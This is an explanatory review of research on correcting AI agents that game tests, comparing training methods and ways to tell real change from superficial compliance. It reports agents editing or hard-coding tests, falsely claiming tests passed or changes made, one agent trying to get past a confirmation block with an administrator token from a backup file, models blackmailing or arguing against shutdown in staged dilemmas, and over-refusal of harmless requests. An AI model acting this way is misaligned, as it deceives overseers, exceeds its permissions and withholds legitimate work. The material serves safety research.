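| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas like the test | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

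The amount of data doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because the results were similar when the researchers used 8,000 transcripts of each kind. But the added paragraph may have changed more than the reasons, since it also affected which values the AI expressed and what it proposed to do instead. The reasons here are the explanations in the response itself, not the separate reasoning that a model can write before it answers, which the researchers had turned off.

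### Giving advice to somebody else

In the most efficient training data, the user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to choose a threshold because the people responsible for the grid should make that decision. It suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers and looking for ways to speed up approval.

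Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, even though the AI had no tools and faced no threat in these conversations. The researchers made the data in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. Claude invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted a prompt for each scenario.
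4. Claude improved the prompt, for instance by making the user sound more like a real person.
5. Claude answered it, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Nearly all the benefit depended on step 6, the final rewrite. Without it, the rate of harmful acts was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out step 4 instead gave a rate of 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full process.

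Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations aren't enough and that a model must learn why the behaviour makes sense. This is plausible, but the six-step experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and they probably already contained some reasons before the rewrite. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, the advice or both. A cleaner test would keep the improved advice and remove only the reasons.

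There is better evidence that training on near-copies of the test did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. It lowered the rate of harmful acts in the staged dilemmas, but it didn't improve scores on automated audits of other situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of those audits. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. The two models also differed in many other ways.

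Similar training data for the shipping error might show users asking whether they can loosen a failing check to meet a deadline, and the model explaining who would be harmed. Nobody has shown that this would stop an agent from editing tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

### Reading about the principles first

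A developer can also teach the reasons through documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about its constitution, and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of them lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is higher than the earlier 22% because these models had received only general chat training after the documents and because it covers blackmail alone.

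The stories narrated the AI's reasons as well as its actions. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and they weren't about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut the rates of blackmail and other harmful acts by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories mattered, and say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

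Training on documents about good behaviour doesn't always help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action, and another copy on the same number about AIs that chose the wrong one. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. After both copies went through reasoning training, the first did better on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but the two showed no consistent difference on more realistic chat and agent tests.

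OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so these models never saw demonstrations of the good behaviour that half the documents described. Li and colleagues trained two open models on documents about their spec and then on demonstrations, which were short conversations that followed it. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The conversations involved no tools, but the test put each model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that it was about to be replaced.

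| Model | Harmful acts before this training | After conversations with written reasoning | After documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The comparison method in the third column already included reasons, because the model learned to reason about the spec before answering. The documents therefore added something that demonstrations with reasoning hadn't supplied. How much they added depends on the model. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, Qwen2.5's rate was 48% without the documents and 3% with them, but Qwen3's rates were 14% and 11%.

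The documents' advantage also depends on the number of demonstrations, which Li and colleagues varied from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3, a model trained on the documents needed only about a tenth as many demonstrations with written reasoning to reach the same result as one that wasn't. With plenty of these demonstrations, the rate of harmful acts was close to zero with or without the documents, though a harder test might still find a difference. Documents seem most useful when demonstrations are scarce, as they often are for a newly discovered error, but this experiment used a lot of them, 41 million tokens in total.

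### Adding reasons or adding rules

A developer who writes a model spec has to decide how much to explain. There is a good case for relying on explicit rules, because they make a model's behaviour more predictable and are easier to check. A script can detect whether an agent changed a test file, but not whether it cared about the shop's customers. A long list of specific rules can also settle cases that a general value leaves vague.

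Anthropic recognises some of these advantages in Claude's constitution, though it generally favours judgment. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic describes rules there as predictable and easy to evaluate, but warns that they don't anticipate every situation and "can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly". The experiments on instruction files didn't settle whether giving reasons helps in situations the rules don't anticipate.

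Li and colleagues tested both approaches with three specs built on the same five rules. The examples below are invented, because the real rules weren't about software tests.

| Spec | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | "Do not change tests to make them pass." |
| Rules with reasons | The same rule, followed by "Tests are there to reveal faults before customers are harmed, and changing one hides the fault." |
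| Rules with sub-rules | The same rule, followed by "Do not skip a failing test. Do not write special cases for the inputs that a test uses." |

The two longer specs were the same length, and the amount of training data was the same for all three. Adding either reasons or sub-rules to the rules lowered the average rate of harmful acts.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning to look for policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own rules to justify something harmful. On Qwen2.5, they found it in 20% of cases with rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Reasons were more effective against this problem, although the difference on Qwen3 was small.

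An agent in the shipping project could misuse a policy by deciding that a data-quality check isn't technically a test. A sub-rule would prevent this only if somebody had thought of data-quality checks, whereas the reason behind the rule already covers them. The spec with reasons still kept all five rules, and the one with sub-rules also improved behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that developers should replace rules with values.

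Reasons made little difference in a later experiment. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three versions of a 20-billion-parameter model, each on a different constitution with the same five rules. One constitution gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one justified the other rules by appealing to American interests. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking the rules. Afterwards, the three versions differed little on tests of misbehaviour and honesty.

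This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because Li and colleagues didn't reward their models for breaking the rules in this comparison. American interests are also a strange reason for refusing to help anyone cause serious harm, and a reason that fits a rule poorly may do little to help a model apply it.

### What the added text contributes

A reason adds text to each training example, and the extra text alone may change what a model learns. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) examined this using a simple habit, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on maths solutions written this way, then asked it questions on other subjects, such as what gift to buy. Some versions of the training data had an extra sentence before each solution.

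| Extra sentence in the training data | Non-maths answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

The statement about boxing doesn't explain why answers belong in a box, so it's a rule, though the researchers call it a reason. The result is therefore better evidence for combining demonstrations with an explicit rule than for explaining the rule. The effect remained strong when the sentence appeared at different points in the solution, so the model had not simply learned to write the sentence and then immediately act on it. The effect also remained when the training ignored the boxed answer itself.

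De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the effect of the irrelevant sentence. Other irrelevant sentences raised the rate to between 21.5% and 62.5%. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to reasons may therefore come from adding text of any kind. The comparison between refusals with and without ethical reasons needs a similar control, with irrelevant text in place of the reasons.

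In two further experiments, de la Fuente and Conmy used actual reasons. They trained a small model on advice that took animal suffering into account. One version of the data explained this concern, while another gave the same recommendations but justified them on practical grounds. On 200 new prompts, the model trained with the animal-welfare reasons expressed more concern for animals than the other. Reasons can also strengthen bad behaviour. In the second experiment, the model learned to argue against its own shutdown, and the data with the most explicit reasons produced the strongest self-preservation.

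These scores partly reflect imitation. The judge looked for expressions of concern about animals, and the training data that included reasons contained more of them. A model could learn to express concern without making different decisions.

The added reasons also made the small model less accurate on difficult science questions when GPT-4.1 wrote them. The model lost less accuracy when it rewrote the answers itself, but the new behaviour was then weaker. De la Fuente and Conmy found a similar loss of accuracy after they trained Qwen3-32B on the conversations from the study by Li and colleagues. Mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated questions prevented most of this loss and kept the rate of harmful acts low.

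A clear written statement of a value doesn't tell a developer what else the training will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, using values from Anthropic's constitution. They then measured how training on each of 49 values affected the models' behaviour on 66. If a model acted on a value in a share *a* of test conflicts before training and a larger share *a′* afterwards, the effect was

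(*a′* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

This is the fraction of the possible improvement that the model achieved. The researchers then tried to predict which values would change together. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted this, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. Comparing examples of the behaviour also worked better than comparing descriptions. Two values that sound alike to the person writing a spec may be quite separate in the model, so the developer has to test for unintended changes.

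### Principles that nobody demonstrates

Baines and colleagues tested whether reasons are enough for a model to apply a principle it has learned from documents but never seen demonstrated. They invented a world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter of seven clauses determines the right crew. The documents covered all seven clauses, but the demonstrations showed the AI using only five.

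The models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without examples of an AI applying them.

Demonstrations can even make a model less likely to follow rules it has only read about. In another experiment, models learned a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules from documents, then trained on demonstrations that used only four of the rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other four in 75% of suitable problems before the demonstrations and 50% after about a thousand of them. The model may have learned from the demonstrations that programmers don't use the other four rules.

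A small share of contradictory demonstrations can outweigh many documents. In the trading world, the cheapest crew sometimes differed from the one the charter required. After reading the documents and training on 8,192 demonstrations in which the two always matched, GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew in 90% of the cases where they differed. When the researchers changed just 2% of the demonstrations to favour the cheapest crew, this fell to 13%, although the model still spoke well of the charter.

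Documents gave more protection in the test with the company's email, but it was far from complete. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Qwen2.5's good demonstrations with bad ones, the rate of harmful acts rose from 6% to 31% in the version trained on the documents, and reached 65% in the version without them. A developer who explains at length why an agent shouldn't edit tests, but leaves a few edited tests in the training transcripts, could therefore undo much of the benefit.

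More varied demonstrations can also rule out the wrong principles. The transcripts for the shipping error could include incorrect tests that the agent fixes and failing data-quality checks that it leaves in place. The rule "Never touch a file in the test folder" would no longer fit the data.

Some evidence suggests that variety helps. Kutasov and colleagues added tools the model didn't need and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety-training chats. The model then improved faster on the staged dilemmas, even though the users' requests were the same. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and honest behaviour in realistic scenarios, and found improvements beyond the subjects covered in training.

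### Training a model to apply new principles

All these methods teach a particular set of principles, so a developer who adds a principle may have to train the model again. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to apply whatever principles are in their context. The model drafts a response, compares it with each principle, and revises it if necessary.

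Training has two stages. The model first imitates examples of this process, with critiques and revisions written by GPT-4.1. Each prompt comes with 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125, so the model can't succeed by memorising one fixed set. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model when a judge prefers its revision to its draft. The judge also compares the draft with the original model's response, because otherwise the model could earn rewards by writing bad drafts that are easy to improve.

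Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on principles that weren't in the training pool. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's response, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| Compared with the original model | New general principles | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the principles in its prompt | 82.5% to 94.7% | 51.5% to 82.4% | 63.0% to 90.5% |
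| With the principles and a procedure for criticising and revising its answer | 66.8% to 86.9% | 57.2% to 80.2% | 59.9% to 86.3% |

The training therefore helped with unfamiliar principles, even in subjects it hadn't covered. All five models also committed fewer serious violations on the new general principles than they had with the principles in the prompt alone. For one model, the researchers compared the new method with Constitutional AI, an older method that trains a model on a fixed set of principles. The judge preferred the new method in 77% of cases on new general principles and 59% in finance, even when both models had the principles in their prompts.

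The judge was another language model, and it may have slightly favoured the trained model. In a smaller check, a majority of human annotators preferred the trained model's response in 85% of comparisons, while the judge preferred it in 91%. Some of the gain also came from the trained model revising its drafts more often. Among cases where both the trained and the prompted model had revised, the trained model's advantage was small enough to be due to chance for the two Olmo models.

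This approach could help correct repeated errors, because a team could add a rule to the context and rely on the model's training to apply it. In the shipping project, the agent would compare its planned edit with the rule about tests before making it. But the training principles were mostly about how to answer people, such as being friendly or presenting information accessibly. Bell and colleagues tested only written responses, where following a principle doesn't stop the model from finishing its task.

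## How can a real change be told from superficial compliance?

An agent can quote a rule correctly and pass every familiar test while behaving as before everywhere else. The best evidence of a real change comes from cases not used to make the fix, judged by results that the agent can't see or alter. This evidence is still limited, because recent models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

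### Obeying the wording of a rule

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) measured how a one-page rules file changed the work of four coding agents. The agents added features to small web services, and Dhuri scored the results with hidden tests written from the task descriptions. For comparison, the agents also did the tasks with no file and with a neutral file of about the same length.

One line of the rules file required an idempotency key for any operation that might be retried. The key is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. Another line told the agents to implement exactly what each task asked for. Dhuri hadn't planned for these lines to conflict, but one agent, Codex CLI, began to require the key in operations where the task didn't mention one. The hidden tests never send a key, so Codex CLI's programs rejected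 valid requests.

Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests with no file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the rules file. The rules file changed the other three agents' scores by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests had passed. The tests it had written did pass, because they were based on the same reading of the rule as its code.

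That reading was defensible. The file also included a rule to resolve ambiguity in favour of the strictest reading consistent with the task, and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's view of what the tasks meant. The 11 steps came from only four projects, because the mistake in a project's first step carried over into later ones. The result is better evidence that obeying a rule can worsen an agent's work than that the agent was trying to look compliant.

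Another agent cited a rule after trying to break it. In this part of the study, the file required a second person to confirm any destructive action, and a separate program blocked such actions and logged the attempts. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, ended one run by reporting that it lacked the required confirmation, but the program had already blocked seven of its requests. One of them used an administrator's access token from a backup file. The agent did disclose these attempts.

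Agents can also comply with a rule they have never read. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, agents given no reminder opened the file with the project's AI policy in only 12 of 347 runs, not counting files that the harness loads automatically. GPT-5.5 still ran the projects' required checks in 92% of its runs. Quoting the requirement in its instructions left the rate at 92%, so the rule evidently wasn't why it ran them. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in 4% of runs without the quotation and 8% with it.

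Some agents in that study wrote that all tests passed when the command log contained no matching check. Some disclosed their use of AI, as the project required, but named the wrong company. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek agents, for instance, signed work as Claude. A program that only looked for a disclosure would have accepted these false ones. After one message naming the broken rule, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in all 27 cases, but its rate of truthful disclosure reached only 55%.

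### What a model says it would do

Asking the agent whether it would edit a test is easy, but the answer may be a poor guide to what it will do. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, compared what models say about shortcuts with what they do. They first gave seven models descriptions of work dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped so that the suite appears to pass. When responding as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers.

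Five of the models then worked as coding agents on 20 small Python tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Ozer and Nti counted an attempt as cheating if the agent edited the test file, or if its final code passed the contradictory test after they restored the original tests. Passing that test indicates that the code contains a special case for it.

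Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen a shortcut when asked, but it cheated in 86% of its attempts. A Qwen model cheated in 69% and a DeepSeek model in 65%. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly reported it in 27%.

No honest program could satisfy all the instructions, so some of this "cheating" may have been a judgment about which instruction mattered most. When the researchers added one sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. A similar sentence might therefore work very well for the shipping agent while the sentence is in its context, but the experiment doesn't show that the change would last after the sentence is removed.

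Strong promises are also too common to be informative. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models committed strongly to compliance in every run and then complied under pressure in 94% to 97% of runs. Their average commitment scores ranged only from 4.90 to 4.98 on a five-point scale. The models with higher scores complied slightly more often, but three models are too few to show a link.

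### Fitting the examples

An agent given a failure record or demonstration can match that specific case without learning what it was meant to teach. For example, when the harness in Gumaan's experiment blocked the small model from repeating a failed call, the model changed the call's text but kept the mistake.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) measures something similar on long engineering tasks, where agents can see only some of the cases their work must handle. The three strongest models scored this way got 48 points on the hidden cases but would have got 64 on the visible ones. Agents expected a gap of only 5.5 points. Gemini 4 Argon converted example drawings into exact computer models but failed on similar drawings it hadn't seen.

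The size of the gap depended on how the hidden cases differed from the visible ones. On five of the nine tasks where both sets of cases were drawn in the same way, the gap was at most 3.1 points. On two other tasks, which required a solution that worked on new machines or in new regions, the agents predicted hidden scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. This evidence is indirect because the visible cases in this benchmark aren't records of past mistakes, but it suggests that testing the shipping agent on a few more parcel weights would miss most of what could go wrong.

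### Knowing the principles without acting on them

A model trained on documents about good behaviour may learn only to recite them. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this after training models on documents about Claude's constitution. They tested each model's factual knowledge of the constitution, asked it open-ended questions about its values, and put it in the staged blackmail dilemma. Models that knew the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less, so the researchers conclude that the models had partly absorbed the content rather than just memorised it.

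This is reasonable evidence, though the models were trained on different numbers of documents, and more documents could improve knowledge and behaviour independently. Kutasov and colleagues report that later reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not the open-ended answers, a result they can't explain. Models also gave different answers when asked "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can describe what Claude is supposed to value without fully presenting those values as its own.

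In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) directly trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its statements and behaviour agree. They asked the model how it handles a category of requests, such as ones that encourage discrimination, and separately gave it a request from that category. Several model judges, each with a different ethical outlook, scored whether the response followed the stated rule. Reinforcement learning then raised the score, either by changing the rule to fit the behaviour (explanation training) or by changing the behaviour to fit the rule (behaviour training).

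To check the result, the researchers had another model, Gemini, read each stated rule and write requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was accurate. Llama refused 36% of them before training, 92% after explanation training and 62% after behaviour training. Behaviour training did more for safety, cutting the success rate of harmful requests on a standard benchmark from 15% to 0.5%. But it also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

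A further measure was how much the stated rule helped Gemini predict whether Llama would refuse:

gain = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain is how much better Gemini predicted Llama's behaviour with Llama's own description than without it. It was −0.09 before training, 0.81 after explanation training and −0.29 after behaviour training. Behaviour training can therefore make a model's description of itself more misleading even as the model becomes safer.

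The improved agreement carried over to new principles. Pres and colleagues left two whole categories of request out of training, along with two principles from the other categories, and the jury's scores rose on both sets. However, the training had rewarded the model for high scores from the same kind of jury. The test with Gemini is more independent, but the researchers didn't try requests designed to expose hidden exceptions.

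Agreement is also easy to achieve when the rule is vague. During development, models often came to report that they follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, but that principle fits almost any behaviour. The researchers prevented this partly by making the model name what it would and wouldn't produce. Similarly, nobody can check whether a coding agent keeps a promise to "handle tests responsibly". After explanation training, the agent might admit that it changes a test's expected values when it can't find the fault. It would still make the error, but the team would know when to expect it.

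Such an admission could become outdated as the model changes. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain which parts of a prompt affected their answers, using explanations of an earlier version's behaviour. Where the earlier and current behaviour differed, the explanations matched the current behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. They did so only when training also kept the behaviour close to the original, so developers can't assume that a trained self-description will stay accurate after a large change.

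### Behaving well when it looks like a test

A fix might also work only in situations that look like a test. This would require the model to recognise tests, which models can often do when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. For a randomly chosen pair with one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each closed-source family, the newest model did best. The study did not measure whether models think about being tested when unprompted, or whether they act on it.

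Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it noticed that it was being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple measurement of internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models they studied. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on a set of test prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal measurement barely predicted which outputs did contain one. The absence of such a sign is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't notice. The result doesn't show that the models noticed without saying so, because the measurement may be a poor measure of awareness on any single prompt.

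The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it voiced suspicion of a test and 39% of other episodes. The difference may arise because suspicion is more common in scenarios where the danger is obvious. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then carried out the hazardous instruction. *SayDo* reports that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes.

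Experiments that alter awareness have also had mixed results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Other studies found larger changes in some models, though not always towards safer behaviour. Ozer and Nti told some of their coding agents that a human would review every file change, and found no reliable reduction in cheating.

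Test recognition will probably remain a problem. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that statements about being tested were significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5's outputs than in those of earlier models. Developers can check how artificial a test looks by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during the test and in ordinary use, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. Similar rates are reassuring, but a model may still recognize a test without mentioning it.

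### Testing the test-editing agent

Suppose the team has used one of the three methods to correct the shipping agent, and it no longer changes the 12 to a 10. The following tests would help show how much the agent has changed.

| Test | What the team does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded and distant cases | Gives the agent a failing sales-tax test, then a failing data-quality check | Cases that nobody on the team thought of |
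| Cases where the rule shouldn't apply | Asks it to correct a test that really is wrong | Whether it resists when an edit is only convenient |
| Removal of the rule | Runs the same tasks without the instruction | Whether the agent would interpret the rule sensibly elsewhere |
| Hidden outcome checks | Restores the original tests and prices parcels of many weights | Whether the checks describe what the shop wants |
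| Audit by outsiders | Asks people who didn't build the fix to look for other ways the agent weakens checks | Rare failures, and whether the agent recognised the audit |
| Retest after further training | Repeats the tests on each new version of the model | Whether the next round of training will undo the fix |

Distant cases matter because a model may behave well only on a narrow range of tasks. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) reports that models with no failures on patient records or refunds often failed when handling confidential fields, while Claude Opus 5.5 showed the reverse pattern. If the shipping agent behaves well on the sales-tax test but loosens the data-quality check, it has probably learned something specific to test files and little about keeping checks honest in general.

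Testing cases where the rule shouldn't apply reveals an agent that avoids violations by doing less. In the same benchmark, the model Nova Pro completed 64 runs with no violations but no correct results either. The team therefore has to score both whether the agent left valid tests alone and whether it finished the work.

If the correction is a line in the instruction file and the agent starts editing tests again when the line is removed, the line was working, but the agent's underlying tendency hasn't changed. A fine-tuned model should keep behaving well without any reminder. If the agent never edits tests, with or without the correction, the tasks can't show whether the correction works. Dhuri had this problem because the agents produced none of the bugs the rules were meant to prevent, even without an instruction file. Testing with a neutral file, as Dhuri did, also helps separate the effect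 of the rule from the effect of any extra text.

Hidden checks are the most direct way to catch hard-coding, but they have to be out of the agent's reach. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), agents got around an experimental restriction while doing their tasks, and an apparently significant effect disappeared once the researchers enforced the restriction where the agents couldn't change it. The checks should also inspect the system, not just the agent's report. In the enterprise benchmark, 290 of the 918 runs with a violation included a false claim that the agent had made a change. Such a claim leaves no incorrect record to find, and the customer thinks the work is done.

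Hidden checks can be wrong too. Codex CLI failed Dhuri's tests partly because the agent and the researcher read the instructions differently. Before the team concludes that the shipping agent is hiding something, someone should read a sample of the failures and consider whether a reasonable programmer could have made the same choice.

Outside auditors are useful because the people who built a fix tend to test for the failures they had in mind. But an audit depends on the agent behaving as it normally would. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable. For a coding agent, auditors could reduce this problem by using real past tasks from the company's projects instead of invented dilemmas.

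Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence that a fix can survive further training. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and put them all through reinforcement learning. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth, and behaviour improved further during the training. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it favoured the same behaviour as the fix. The shipping agent's next round of training might reward it for passing tests, which would work against the fix. The team should retest after that round even if the fix has survived several others.

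### What a fix can hide

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the staged dilemmas didn't improve the results of broader audits. They warn that training so close to a known test can make a problem harder for a developer to detect without reducing it much. A bad result on the dilemmas was a warning before such training, but a good result afterwards could come either from a model that had changed in general or from one that had learned only what to do in those dilemmas.

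Some invented numbers show how much information this costs. Suppose one in five such fixes changes an agent's general tendency, and the other four change only its behaviour on the trained cases. Both kinds pass the known test, so a pass leaves the chance of a real change at 20%. Now suppose the team has a case that it kept out of training, on which an agent with a real change behaves well 90% of the time and one with a superficial change 30%. After one good result, the chance of a real change is

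(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

A second good result on another such case, if independent, raises it to 69%. If the team then trains on those cases too, it can no longer learn much from testing on them.

Training two Claude models on staged dilemmas may have made such scenarios easier for them to recognise as tests, although neither source cited here shows that it did. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025). Haiku 4.5 had often said that it recognised the scenarios as tests, as had Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues report that these are the only two released Claude models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas of this kind.

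Still, it would be odd to leave a known error in place just to keep a test informative. Kutasov and colleagues themselves consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as vulnerability to one way of bypassing a model's safeguards. If a coding agent keeps using an outdated command, a few hundred corrected examples may be enough, because the command isn't a sign of anything broader. The objection to direct training applies when the error is a symptom of a broader problem, and developers often can't tell in advance whether it is.

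Test-editing looks more like a symptom, because hard-coding and loosened quality checks serve the same purpose, and the models that Jose and Stastny trained to cheat on tests also misbehaved in unrelated situations. The team can still train directly on failing tests, and should if the agent is doing damage now. But before training, the team should set aside the data-quality cases and measure how the agent behaves on them, and it should never use those cases in training.
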